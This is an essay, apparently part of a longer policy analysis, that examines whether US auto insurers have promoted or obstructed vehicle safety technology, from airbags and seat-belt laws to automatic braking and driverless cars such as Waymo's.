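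Insurers probably brought airbags into use sooner. Their lawsuit preserved a requirement that forced carmakers to fit some kind of passive restraint just as Ford and others were learning that buyers would accept airbags. Insurers' fleet orders were too small to do much more than keep production going. Albaum points out that customer demand also spread airbags quickly in Canada, Australia and much of Europe, but he thinks that demand grew out of American experience.

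### Did insurers want more write-offs?

Avraham and Porat accept that insurers led the campaign for passive restraints, but complain that they wanted airbags and gave belts "at best only lukewarm support". They draw on Kneuper and Yandle's *Auto Insurers and the Air Bag* (1994) for part of the history, and attribute the preference for airbags to self-interest. Once an airbag inflates, they say, the insurer has to treat the car as a total loss because replacing the bag is expensive. They argue that insurers would rather pay for a wrecked car, whose value they know, than for injuries, whose cost can vary enormously. Belts would have cut injury claims without producing these write-offs. On this view, insurers gave up some safety to get more property claims, and more predictable ones.

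An airbag can turn a repairable car into a write-off. If a crash does $4,500 of damage to a car worth $5,000 and no airbag has inflated, the insurer repairs it. If an airbag has inflated and costs $800 to replace, the repair comes to $5,300, so the insurer pays the owner $5,000 instead. The airbag has added only $500 to the claim. It cannot add more than the $800 replacement cost, because the insurer could always repair the car.

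NHTSA estimated that if every car had airbags, they would inflate in about 0.8% of cars each year. Even if insurers paid the full $800 every time, the cost would be $6.40 a year per insured car. NHTSA's own estimate was $3, and it expected 36% of the cars with inflated airbags to be repaired rather than written off. It also expected airbags to save car insurers $9 to $17 a year per insured car in injury claims. On these estimates, insurers would have paid out less in total even if the airbags had cost them the full $6.40.

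Airbags may have raised property damage costs more than NHTSA expected. *Air Bags and Their Impact on Collision Insurance Losses* (1999), which analysed five years of accidents, found that airbags raised collision losses by 4.6%. If collision claims run at $200 a car each year, that is about $9, or roughly $6 in 1984 prices. This supports Avraham and Porat's point that airbags increase property claims. But insurers decided to back airbags in the 1970s and early 1980s, when forecast injury savings were well above the cost of deployed bags. In the same years they lobbied for stronger bumpers to make repairs rarer, which makes little sense if they wanted more damage to pay for.

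Whether airbags or belts were better for insurers depended on how many people would wear the belts. In NHTSA's 1984 figures, only about one front-seat occupant in eight wore them.

| | Lives saved a year | Saving on car insurance, per car per year | Cost to the buyer over the car's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags, with 12.5% wearing lap belts | 4,410–8,960 | $6–$14, after $3 for inflated bags | $364 |
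| Automatic belts, 20% use | 520–980 | $1–$2 | $51 |
| Automatic belts, 70% use | 5,030–7,510 | $10–$14 | $51 |

If savings rise steadily with belt use, automatic belts would have saved car insurers as much as airbags once somewhere between 50% and 70% of people wore them. In the middle of NHTSA's ranges, belts would also have needed roughly 70% use to save as many lives as airbags. Insurers could therefore have preferred airbags simply because they doubted that most people would wear belts, even if they did not welcome write-offs. That doubt was reasonable with belt use at 12.5%.

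Some evidence supported more optimism. In Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts, 84% of people wore them, compared with 34% in Rabbits with ordinary belts. But the cars with automatic belts had interlocks, and their buyers were not typical.

Insurers themselves used this evidence in court. State Farm and NAII argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that automatic belts would raise belt use substantially. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, the insurance industry and others also argued that if detachable belts were inadequate, NHTSA should require belts that people could not detach. It would be odd for an industry that wanted only airbags to make these arguments, or to decide in 1986 not to support New York when the state asked the court to require airbags. Insurers may simply have expected New York to lose, but those that wanted write-offs had a good reason to join in.

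### Insurers and the belt laws

The insurers' position on laws requiring people to wear the belts already in their cars is harder to explain. NHTSA estimated that if every state had such a law and 70% of people obeyed, the laws would save 5,920 to 7,510 lives a year, about as many as airbags would, without adding to the price of a car. An insurer that cared only about reducing injury claims should have welcomed these laws.

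The 1984 rule complicated that choice. Until April 1989, each qualifying belt law brought the passive restraint requirement closer to cancellation. An insurer that wanted both belts and airbags therefore had reason to hold back from campaigning for strong belt laws, or to favour laws that did not qualify. This would explain lukewarm support for belts just as well as a preference for write-offs would. Such a strategy would also have led to more deaths, since weak laws probably persuade fewer people to buckle up. The Justice Department reported that in early 1987, belt use in states with belt laws ranged from 23% in Kansas to 75% in North Carolina.

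In a statement filed with the Alaska Legislature (1989) in March 1989, NAII said that a bill to make belts compulsory was "worthy of support", but it objected strongly to a provision requiring insurers to cut their rates, which it called "presumptuous". The insurers risked nothing by supporting this law, because although the deadline for cancelling the federal rule was a few weeks away, Alaska had far too few people to affect the outcome. Still, the statement does not fit the idea that insurers wanted people to go without belts.

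Americans ended up with both belt laws and airbags. Belt use rose from 11% in 1980 to around 60% or more in the mid-1990s, by which time every state but New Hampshire had some kind of belt law. An IIHS study, reported in Reason's *Nanny State* (1996), found that airbags cut deaths in front-end collisions by 24% beyond what belts achieve. If about half of deaths happen in front-end crashes and airbags do little in the rest, airbags cut deaths by about 12% overall. NHTSA had predicted a reduction of 20% to 40% for an unbelted person with an airbag. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since many of the drivers IIHS studied wore belts, but NHTSA's forecast looks optimistic.

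If the savings on injury claims were also half what NHTSA expected, they would have been $4.50 to $8.50 a car, not much more than the cost of inflated bags. Insurers may therefore have gained little from the device they fought for, even before premiums adjusted.

### What insurers wanted

The cost of injury claims is enough to explain why insurers backed passive restraints. But the case is still informative, because insurers' interest in preserving risk gave them a reason to oppose the technology. On NHTSA's figures, once every car had airbags, car insurance premiums would have been about $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion a year lower. With the 5% profit share from the earlier example, insurers as a group would have earned $40 million to $87 million a year less, permanently. They would have gained only modestly from claims falling before premiums did, since airbags were bound to spread gradually.

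When the government repealed the rule in 1981, insurers sued, acting together as they had over bumpers. The carmakers were content with the repeal, so if insurers had wanted to keep the roads dangerous, they could simply have done nothing.

Albaum attributes the earlier change in insurers' attitudes to their view that safety rules could slow the rise in premiums. This explanation also fits the airbag fight. Inflation was high for much of the 1970s, so insurers stood to benefit from anything that held claims down. A lasting loss of $87 million spread over the whole industry would have seemed remote by comparison.

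Mutual ownership mattered less than Avraham and Porat's theory suggests. State Farm and Nationwide, which led the litigation, are mutuals, but Allstate and Travelers, which had shareholders, also bought airbag cars.

Insurers were also enthusiastic because carmakers and their customers would pay for airbags. NHTSA estimated that airbags would cost $364 over the life of a car and save only $44 to $97 on car insurance, after the cost of replacing inflated bags. No insurer would have bought airbags for its customers at that price, but insurers could ignore the price when lobbying for a federal rule.

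In this case the public gained from the insurers' disregard for the price. Insurance pays only part of what a death costs, so a device can be worth having even if it never pays for itself through lower premiums. NHTSA calculated that airbags would cost the average buyer $206 to $288 more than they saved on car, health and life insurance. At ten million new cars a year, that is $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion, or roughly $230,000 to $650,000 for each life saved, without counting the serious injuries prevented. If airbags saved only half as many lives as NHTSA expected, the cost would be at most about $1.3 million a life, before adjusting for the smaller insurance savings. But insurers would have had the same reason to lobby for a device that cost $3,000 and saved the same $44 to $97, so their support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule is worth its cost.

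For most of the airbag fight, safer cars were good for both insurers and the public, so that evidence cannot show whether insurers were concerned about safety or about claims. In Alaska, the two interests diverged. NAII was happy for the state to make drivers wear seat belts, but it did not want the state to decide how much of the savings drivers would get back. Its argument was fair, since nobody could know in advance how many people would obey the law or how far claims would fall. It also had an obvious interest, because insurers would keep whatever the belts saved until premiums came down.

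## Whether insurers reward safer cars and pay for safety themselves

Carmakers and their customers were going to pay for the airbags that insurers campaigned for. A stricter test of how much insurers want fewer accidents is how much of their own money they give up, by charging less for safer cars or by paying for safety work.

NAII had complained that nobody could know in advance how far Alaska's belt law would cut claims, and experience in other states bore this out. NHTSA's *Safety Belt Use and Automobile Insurance* (1988), a report to Congress, covers four states where regulators made insurers charge less for injury cover after a belt law passed. Texas ordered a 21% cut in 1986 but reduced it to 5% two years later, once it had crash data. Massachusetts ordered an 11.2% cut, expecting belt use to rise by 43 percentage points. It rose by 17, voters repealed the law, and prices went up again.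 Even so, NHTSA estimated that higher belt use cut car insurers' payouts by $1 billion to $2.5 billion in 1987, or about $9 to $27 per insured car. No state that largely left prices to insurers ordered a cut.

### Airbag discounts

Many insurers offered airbag discounts voluntarily. From November 1986 the Insurance Services Office, a bureau that pools claims data and advises insurers on prices, recommended 30% off for cars with automatic belts or full front airbags. The discount applied only to coverage for the medical bills of people in the customer's own car. That coverage made up 10% to 20% of the premium, so the discount cut the whole bill by 3% to 6%, and most drivers saved $5 to $20 a year. NHTSA estimated that airbags cost $364 over the life of a car, so even $20 a year for ten years would have repaid little more than half the cost.

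Insurers could not easily have funded larger rewards for airbags from their own savings. In most states, if another driver caused the crash, that driver's liability insurer paid for most of the injuries, so it saved the most when an airbag reduced them. As with LoJack, an insurer that rewarded its own customers for having airbags was partly saving money for its rivals.

| Insurer, April 1988 | Share of US car premiums | Automatic belts | Driver airbag | Full front airbags |
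|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm | 15.1% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Allstate | 8.7% | None | 20% | 30% |
| Farmers | 4.7% | None | None | None |
| Nationwide | 4.1% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| USAA | 1.9% | 30% | 60% | 60% |

Some of these discounts were closer to advertising than to pricing. State Farm called its discounts "a gesture of support" and said they did not reflect its claims. It offered 40% off for cars with both airbags and automatic belts, though no manufacturer made such a car. USAA promised customers $300 if they bought a car with an optional airbag in 1988, after Transportation Secretary Jim Burnley challenged insurers to offer incentives. Only five models on sale that March qualified. An industry trying to keep airbags off the road would not have made these offers, but they cost insurers so little that they are weak evidence of how much insurers would sacrifice for safety.

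### Anti-lock brakes

USAA also announced a 5% discount in 1988 for anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can keep steering. Insurers had urged carmakers to fit them. In January 1994 HLDI and IIHS compared cars with anti-lock brakes to the same models without them and found no difference in how often owners filed claims or in the average payment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Lock Brakes Slammed by Insurance Study*. Ford and General Motors defended the brakes, and carmakers objected that the sample was very small.

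NHTSA reached the same conclusion from its own data. Cars with anti-lock brakes hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Some drivers lengthened their stopping distance by pumping the pedal, as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes. Insurers also suspected that some people drove faster because they trusted the brakes. In 1996 IIHS reported that people in cars with anti-lock brakes were more likely to die in crashes (the Los Angeles Times' *Study Says Death More Likely With Anti-Lock Brakes*).

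By then USAA had told 2.5 million customers that it was ending the discount everywhere except New York, New Jersey and Florida, which required it. State Farm had never offered it outside those three states. A General Motors spokesman complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Insurers Doubt Value of Anti-Lock Brakes* (1995) that the companies that had pushed for the brakes were now withdrawing the discount. Some brake makers said privately that insurers were cutting costs at their customers' expense. Ending the discount saved insurers money, but it looks like accurate pricing, since a government agency had also found no net benefit from the brakes.

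Some states still require insurers to give discounts for anti-lock brakes, even though the evidence no longer supports the requirement. New York requires one for factory-fitted anti-lock brakes (New York State Senate's *Motor vehicle liability, comprehensive and collision insurance rates*), and Florida also makes the discount compulsory (Florida Senate's *Insurance discounts for specified motor vehicle equipment* (2024)). For collision-avoidance technology, Florida law provides only that the regulator "may approve" a discount (FindLaw's *Insurance discounts for specified motor vehicle equipment*). A compulsory discount does little once nearly every car qualifies, because an insurer that must take 5% off every premium can offset it by raising its starting price 5.3%.

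### Did airbag cars cost insurers more?

In the 1990s three economists used insurers' own data to argue that airbags had made claims worse. Peterson and Hoffer (1994), in *The Impact of Airbag Adoption on Relative Personal Injury*, studied every model from 1989 to 1991 with published HLDI injury figures. After a model gained airbags, its injury claims and collision losses never improved relative to other cars, and both usually got worse.

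Peterson, Hoffer and Millner (1995), in *Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive?*, tested an explanation called offsetting behaviour, the idea that people who feel safer take more risks. They found that injury claims rose significantly for models that gained airbags between 1989 and 1993. *The Air Bag Peril*, in The Wilson Quarterly, points out that claims fell for models that the maker had also enlarged. The economists also concluded from accident reports that drivers of airbag cars were more often at fault in fatal crashes between vehicles. Peterson told Reason that an airbag let him drive more aggressively without more risk.

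If airbags led people to drive less carefully, the airbags protected those drivers less than expected and put other people in more danger. But the claims data could not show that anyone had changed how they drove, because risky drivers might have been choosing cars with airbags, which would also raise those cars' claims.

Harless and Hoffer (2003), in *Testing for Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment Among Drivers of Airbag-Equipped Vehicles*, tried to separate the two explanations. They used data on fatal accidents, including each driver's previous record and any driver actions that contributed to the crash. They also re-examined the injury claims and found a third possible explanation. The share of new cars going to daily rental firms more than doubled while airbags were spreading, and people driving rental cars were much more likely to commit serious driving offences.

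Such a change can have a large effect. If rental cars generate three times as many injury claims as other cars, and their share of a model's sales rises from 5% to 12%, the model's claims go up by about 13% even though nobody is driving differently. Hoffer co-wrote both earlier papers, which makes his later doubts about them more persuasive.

The reanalysis weakens the case that airbags made people reckless without disproving it. According to Purdue News, a later study that followed the same households over time found that airbags and anti-lock brakes did not change the probability of an accident or injury, which the researchers took as a sign of offsetting behaviour. These results are compatible with IIHS's finding that airbags cut deaths in front-end collisions, because deaths make up a tiny share of injury claims, so a device can save lives without giving insurers any saving to pass on.

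State Farm eventually dropped its airbag discount for newer cars, since every new car had airbags by 2000 and the discount no longer distinguished one from another. It instead offered up to 40% off medical cover, based on what it had paid for injuries to people in each model (Insurance Journal (2000)). The difference came to no more than about $50 a year, according to the Everett Herald's *Bigger cars get insurance break*.

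The biggest discounts went mostly to luxury cars, vans and sport utility vehicles. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America objected that he would get the biggest discount for driving a tank. He had a point, because the discount depended only on how well a car protected the people inside it, and the price of liability cover did not change.

### Automatic braking and the cost of repairs

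Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision, has a much better record than anti-lock brakes. An HLDI study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, summarised in IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), found that cars with front automatic braking alone had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Cars with the fullest set of driver assistance features had 39% fewer. Claims for injuries to other people were 9% and 21% lower, respectively, although the 21% figure was not statistically significant. The better-equipped Mazdas were also newer and had improved versions of the braking system, so the extra features do not explain the whole difference.

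When cars with crash avoidance features do crash, the crashes cost more. *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (Moore, 2026) compares otherwise identical cars from 2017 to 2022 with and without a bundle of these features.

| Cars with the features, compared with those without | Number of claims | Average claim | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the customer's own car | About 10% lower | About 10% higher | About 5% lower |
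| Damage to other people's vehicles | Almost 40% lower | About 15% higher | Almost 30% lower |

(The rounded figures for the customer's own car do not multiply out exactly.)

Sensors are expensive to replace and often need recalibrating, but this cannot explain why claims for damage to other people's vehicles also cost more on average. Moore argues that the average rises because the features mostly prevent cheap, low-speed crashes. Suppose 100 cars have eight crashes a year that cost $2,000 each and two that cost $12,000 each, for a total of $40,000 and an average of $4,000 per crash. If automatic braking prevents four of the cheaper crashes, the total falls to $32,000, but the average rises to $5,333.

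Premiums may not fall even when safety features reduce claims. The car in the first example has $700 of expected claims a year. Suppose $250 of this is for damage to the car in crashes, $150 for damage to other people's property, $250 for injuries and $50 for theft and other losses. If the features cut the first three by 5%, 30% and 10%, claims fall by about $83. But if only a quarter of cars have the features, the average saving across all cars is about $21. Repair prices have risen by more than 40% since 2020, or nearly 6% a year. One year of that increase adds $23 to the $400 of damage claims, so premiums would rise slightly.

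At a symposium hosted by the insurer Travelers in 2014, industry experts had already said that bills might not fall soon, because repairs cost more and some drivers switched the systems off to avoid false alarms (Claims Journal). Owners of equipped cars can still pay less than their neighbours if insurers price by model, as State Farm began to do for injury coverage in 2000. Whether they do depends on each insurer's prices, and HLDI's figures measure only what insurers pay out.

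Automatic braking has spread mostly without insurance discounts. In 2016, 20 carmakers that sold nearly all new cars in the United States promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make it standard by September 2022. NHTSA issued a rule requiring it in 2024, though Nader (2024) complained that the rule gave carmakers until 2029 to comply fully. As with airbags, insurers did not have to pay for the equipment.

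### Who pays for the lobby

After their 1988 defeat in California, insurers agreed to fund a road safety lobby, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. Consumer groups and insurers, who had often fought each other, launched it in September 1989 to push for compulsory safety features and a return to the 55 mph speed limit on all interstate highways (the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989)). Liberty Mutual, Nationwide, State Farm and Allstate were among its first funders.

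Advocates is cheap to run. Nader put its budget at $2.2 million a year in 2024, and the cost of joining at about $200,000 for each insurer. According to Nader, a 2020 report by the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation credited its work with saving insurers $773 billion since 1990. That is roughly $10,000 for every dollar of its budget over that period. Advocates can't deserve all the credit, since many other people worked for the same laws, but insurers would have got their money back even if it deserved only one ten-thousandth.

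In 2024 Nader complained that GEICO, one of the largest American car insurers, still did not contribute to the lobbying. He wrote that GEICO had $189 billion in cash, but its parent company, Berkshire Hathaway, held that money. A year earlier he had also named Progressive. Both companies benefit from new safety rules whether or not they help to win them. For an insurer with a tenth of the market, the $200,000 contribution would pay for itself if the lobbying cut the industry's claims by $2 million a year, but the insurer would gain more if its rivals paid instead. Three of the four early funders that Nader names are mutuals. The fourth, Allstate, has shareholders, as do GEICO and Progressive.

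### The levy insurers opposed

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, studied 120 crashes involving children and found five in which a passenger airbag had killed a child who would otherwise have survived with minor injuries or none. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) asked states to consider setting aside 0.1% of car insurance premiums for road safety, which would have made every insurer contribute and raised about $110 million a year nationwide.

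The American Insurance Association and NAII praised the study but rejected the levy. David Snyder, a lawyer for the association, called it "a hidden tax on auto insurance" that would pay for an ill-defined state programme, and NAII's spokeswoman said insurers were already doing more than their share (Dever (1996), in *Two Insurance Groups Not Pleased with NTSB Proposal*). Insurers had just joined carmakers, airbag suppliers and others in pledging $10 million for a campaign on airbags, child seats and belt laws (Maloney (1996), in *Department of Transportation Sets Coalition for Air Bag Safety*). But that was a single pledge shared among several industries, and the levy would have raised 11 times as much every year.

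Snyder's doubts about public information were reasonable. In the four crashes involving rear-facing child seats, the cars carried warnings about airbags, but none of the parents reported seeing them. The NTSB also had examples of successful programmes. In North Carolina, insurers contributed $4.5 million over five years to a campaign that combined publicity with police checkpoints. Belt use reached 83%, and car insurers acknowledged savings of $34 million in the first two years. In British Columbia, each dollar spent on road safety cut claims by $8. The public insurer there had a monopoly on basic cover, so it did not have to share the savings with rivals.

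On a $1,000 premium with $700 of expected claims, the levy would have been $1, and a cut in claims of one seventh of one per cent would have covered it. Insurers could also have passed it on to their customers. Yet the same associations had backed a passive restraint rule that, on NHTSA's estimates, could cost car buyers more than $2 billion a year after insurance savings. Insurers were keen on safety when someone else bought the equipment, but when they spent their own money they preferred small sums that they could control and advertise, and they stopped paying when they saw no reason in the claims data to continue.

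A company that wants fewer claims would still rather have someone else pay to prevent them, so insurers could oppose the levy without wanting roads to stay dangerous. The levy would also have ended free-riding, since every insurer would have paid in proportion to its sales. The associations' opposition suggests that their members cared more about controlling the money than about dividing the cost fairly.

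## Self-driving cars: the safety technology that could shrink auto insurance

Based on NHTSA's figures, airbags would have cost insurers at most $87 million a year in lasting profit. Self-driving cars could cost insurers billions by replacing the drivers whose mistakes cause most crashes. If insurers ever resist safer technology to protect their revenue, we should expect them to resist self-driving cars.

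### How much safer the cars are

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Engineers class these cars as Level 4, meaning they need no human driver but work only in certain places and conditions.

In December 2024 Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), published a study comparing liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with the number that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. Swiss Re estimated the human number from its records of more than 500,000 claims.

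*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a later study by IIHS researchers, compared the crashes of driverless cars and human drivers. The researchers took the driverless cars' crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the human drivers' crashes from state databases of police reports. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in the period studied, and human drivers covered about 222 billion in the same places, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

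| | Driverless miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability claims for property damage (Swiss Re) | 25.3 million | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Liability claims for injury (Swiss Re) | 25.3 million | 2 | 26 | 92% |
| Crashes serious enough to report to police (Teoh and colleagues) | About 50 million | About 64 | About 203 | 68% |

(The crash counts come from multiplying the rates in Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, by 50 million miles.)

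The IIHS reduction is smaller partly because it includes crashes that other people caused. A driverless taxi cannot always avoid a speeding driver, but its insurer usually won't have to pay if one hits it. Injury crashes fell by 81%.

The IIHS result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, because companies must report bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) said it dropped 25% of the incidents because a person was driving, the car was not on a public road, or there was no crash. It then dropped 78% of the rest as too minor. If the researchers dropped Waymo's crashes at that same 78% rate, they would have to be wrong about roughly six in ten of those they dropped as minor for Waymo to look no safer than human drivers.

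Results also varied by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Neither study can show whether the cars prevent deaths, because fatal crashes are so rare. Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each one, so human drivers would average about half a fatal crash in 50 million miles.

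Little of this applies to Waymo's competitors. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive (Carrier Management, 2026), and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers on surface streets also found that its cars had 94% fewer serious injuries and 82% fewer airbag deployments over more than 220 million miles, according to Marginal Revolution's *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles*, a July 2026 post on an economics blog. Waymo has an obvious interest in that comparison. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the IIHS study independent. It is independent of Waymo, but auto insurers fund IIHS, so its publication of the study suggests that the industry is not determined to discredit driverless cars.

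### How much revenue is at stake

Avraham and Porat cite a 2018 forecast that driverless cars would shrink car insurance, insurers' largest line of business, 60% by 2050. The consultancy KPMG had predicted in 2015 that personal car insurance would fall by a similar proportion within 25 years.

Both forecasts predate good claims data, and they depend as much on how quickly people adopt driverless cars as on how safe the cars are. If driverless cars cut claims per mile by 90%, two thirds of all miles would have to be driverless before claims fell by 60%. As of August 2025, the public could ride in fully driverless cars but not buy one, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact* (Odom, 2025), an analysis for the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC).

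Marginal Revolution puts yearly payouts under American car liability and medical cover at $180 billion to $220 billion. If claims are 70% of premiums and profit is 5%, as in the earlier example, payouts of $200 billion would bring insurers about $14 billion a year in profit. If payouts fell by 60%, insurers would lose roughly $8.6 billion of that profit a year. After adjusting for inflation, that is more than 30 times what they stood to lose from airbags.

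The loss is also far away. If all of it came in 2050, it would be equivalent to losing about $53 billion today at a 5% discount rate, or about $9 billion at 10%. Insurers made $28.9 billion on car policies in 2025 alone. Some of the decline would come much earlier than 2050, but an executive who expects to retire in ten years still has a fairly weak reason to fight driverless cars.

Insurers could also win back some of the lost premiums by covering the fleets. Marginal Revolution reports that each Waymo car carries $5 million of liability cover, far more than most drivers have. But a company with thousands of cars and its own crash data may decide it doesn't need an insurer.

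### The General Motors petition

Avraham and Porat's main evidence of obstruction comes from a dispute over cars without steering wheels. In January 2018 General Motors (GM) asked NHTSA for permission to put up to 2,500 such cars a year on the road. The cars would be modified Chevrolet Bolts, also without pedals, and would operate in a ride service that GM controlled. According to NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2019), GM requested a two-year exemption from parts of 16 safety standards.

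Many of the rules made little sense for such a car. One protects the driver's chest from the steering column, and others require warning lights that a driver can see. GM said it would meet the purpose of each rule in other ways, such as sending the warnings to the car's computer.

When NHTSA asked for public comments in 2019, NAMIC replied that the regulator had "no business enabling (automated vehicles) to operate on the roads" without knowing whether they were as safe as existing cars, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Avraham and Porat say insurers even sought a complete denial of the petition, but Reuters names the Union of Concerned Scientists as the group asking for rejection, though NAMIC's position came close to that. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, also wanted NHTSA to reject the petition.

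Those two groups had no premiums to protect, so opposing the petition did not require a financial motive. There were good reasons for caution. NHTSA said it had never had to compare a car that made all its own driving decisions with one driven by a person. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted at least 69 collisions involving GM's test cars in California, although some happened while a person was driving and there was little evidence that GM's cars were legally at fault. GM also expected to raise the cars' speed limits and let them drive in worse weather during the exemption, and to keep using them after it ended.

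NAMIC's demand for proof could have been impossible to meet, since companies cannot show that driverless cars are safe on public roads without using them there. But federal standards did not prohibit driverless cars that kept their steering wheels and pedals, and Waymo built its record in cars of that kind. Rejecting the petition would have delayed one car design without stopping the technology's development.

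The objection also came from the mutual side of the industry, which is awkward for Avraham and Porat's theory because they expect mutuals to be keener on prevention. Managers of a mutual may still want to keep the business large, though. GM petitioned again in 2022 for the Cruise Origin, a purpose-built vehicle, this time seeking exemptions from parts of only six standards, according to NHTSA's *General Motors—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2022).

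### Headlights, inattentive drivers and Tesla premiums

IIHS objected to GM's plan to leave high-beam headlights off its driverless cars. Avraham and Porat consider the objection a pointless barrier, because driverless cars sense their surroundings with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. GM made the same argument and said it would keep the low beams.

They leave out the reason IIHS gave. David Zuby, its chief research officer, wrote that GM planned to use cameras for some of the car's functions and that cameras need light, according to FenderBender's *IIHS* (2019). GM did describe cameras in its petition, but the ones NHTSA mentions in its discussion of mirrors faced backwards, so high beams would not have helped them. The objection may have been weak, but it would have done little to keep the car off the road, because the Bolt already had high beams and GM could have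 satisfied IIHS cheaply.

Zuby also wanted the car not to start a trip until every passenger had buckled up, much like the interlock that Congress banned in 1974. That would have reduced injuries and injury claims, so the request is evidence that the institute did not want more of either.

Insurers' warnings about drivers who rely too much on automation concern partly automated cars, not driverless ones. In most cars with automated features, the driver must watch the road and take over when the system fails. In 2019 the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency with nothing to gain from crashes, told senators that partly automated cars deserved as much attention as fully driverless ones, and more urgently. Insurers had also seen some drivers misuse another safety technology, anti-lock brakes.

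Odom's more recent version of the warning is harder to defend. He asks whether driver assistance might cause accidents that a human would have avoided, but offers no evidence that it causes more accidents than it prevents. He accepts that the technology reduces accidents, and cites IIHS and HLDI figures showing that cars with automatic emergency braking have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The warning also doesn't apply to a Waymo taxi, which has no driver to become inattentive.

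Avraham and Porat's remaining example is the price of insuring a Tesla. They report quotes of up to $10,000 a year, compared with up to about $4,000 for luxury cars, and suggest that insurers were reluctant to cover autonomous vehicles. But the highest quote may reflect the driver's age, record or address. Teslas in 2019 were also not autonomous, since their drivers remained responsible. More importantly, if insurers had charged far more than the claims justified, any one of them could have won those customers by charging less. Tesla itself began selling insurance to owners in California in 2019.

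### What the insurers' associations want

In February 2020, NAMIC and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), the successor to the associations that had fought for airbags, sent Congress fuller accounts of their position. The table lists their demands alongside Odom's 2025 concerns.

| | Safety | Data access | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAMIC, 2020 | Drop outdated rules; add public standards and outside checks | Timely, complete crash data for setting prices | Keep existing legal principles |
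| APCIA, 2020 | Make exemptions rare; let the government recall unsafe systems | Let owners share their car's data with anyone; require a recorder in every automated car | No blanket immunity for manufacturers, no strict liability for owners |
| Odom, 2025 | Fill the gap left by the lack of compulsory tests | Settle who owns the data and whether insurers may use it | Settle who is at fault when a computer drives |

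The safety demands could delay driverless cars. APCIA worried that the government lacked the resources to monitor a large increase in exempted cars, and asked in its *Statement of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association* (2020) that exemptions be rare. NAMIC had softened its position since attacking the GM petition nine months earlier. In its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2020), NAMIC accepted that rules written for human drivers should not hold the technology back and suggested pairing broad exemptions with new safety tests. It also saw many drawbacks in requiring government approval before a car goes on sale.

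Insurers need the data mainly for their own business. After a crash, an adjuster can interview a human driver but not software, so the insurer needs the car's records to work out who should pay. Insurers also need these records to set premiums. If only the carmaker has them, it can sell insurance to its own customers while other insurers lack the information to price the risk accurately. Access to the data therefore protects insurers from a new competitor, but it also helps them identify and reward safer cars.

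APCIA's position on liability is the most informative of these. It opposed strict liability for owners, which would make them pay for crashes that their car's software caused, and so would keep them buying liability cover even if they never drove. An industry intent on preserving demand should have supported that rule. By also opposing immunity for manufacturers, APCIA kept open the possibility of recovering money from carmakers. Its position is largely an attempt to shift losses, though to the companies best able to prevent the crashes.

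### Insurers' response to the new evidence

Caution should fade as good data arrive, and at IIHS it seems to have done so. IIHS questioned GM's plans in 2019, but in 2026 it published a comparison favourable to driverless cars and asked NHTSA to improve the crash reports, partly by having companies report their monthly mileage in each location. It also suggested matching the reporting threshold to that for human drivers, which would greatly reduce the number of crashes companies must report. A lobbyist against driverless cars would have wanted companies to keep reporting minor crashes, because those reports make the cars look worse.

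NAMIC's position has changed less. In 2025 Odom wrote that the race to develop the technology seemed to outweigh concern for safety. He gave detailed figures on driver assistance but no crash rates for driverless cars, although Waymo and Swiss Re had published theirs eight months earlier. In its announcement of the analysis, NAMIC (2025) described "dangerous gaps" in insurance and the law while promising to support safe innovation. An association with many small members may be slow to change its mind. But NAMIC's persistence despite better data is stronger evidence for Avraham and Porat's argument than anything it said in 2019, when little good data existed.

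Individual insurers have reason to act sooner than their associations. In January 2026 Lemonade, a young company that sells insurance mostly through an app, announced a policy that charges about half as much per mile when Tesla's driving software is in control. If the whole premium depended on mileage, someone who used the software for half of their miles would save about a quarter of it. Lemonade has little car insurance revenue to protect and can gain by taking customers from larger companies.

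The discount does not prove that the software is twice as safe as a human driver. Drivers may switch it on mostly on easy roads, where they would have had fewer crashes anyway, and Marginal Revolution calls Tesla's safety data murkier than Waymo's. Larger insurers have more to lose if they price the risk wrongly, but if Lemonade is right, waiting will be expensive for its rivals. Odom expects some larger insurers to stop setting a single rate for commercial fleets and to assess highly automated vehicles individually, which could raise or lower prices.

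So far the evidence that insurers have obstructed driverless cars consists mostly of comments and testimony, which cost them almost nothing. By contrast, they sued the government twice to keep the airbag rule. There is no sign of them spending heavily to stop driverless cars, even though they have far more revenue at stake.

### Trial lawyers

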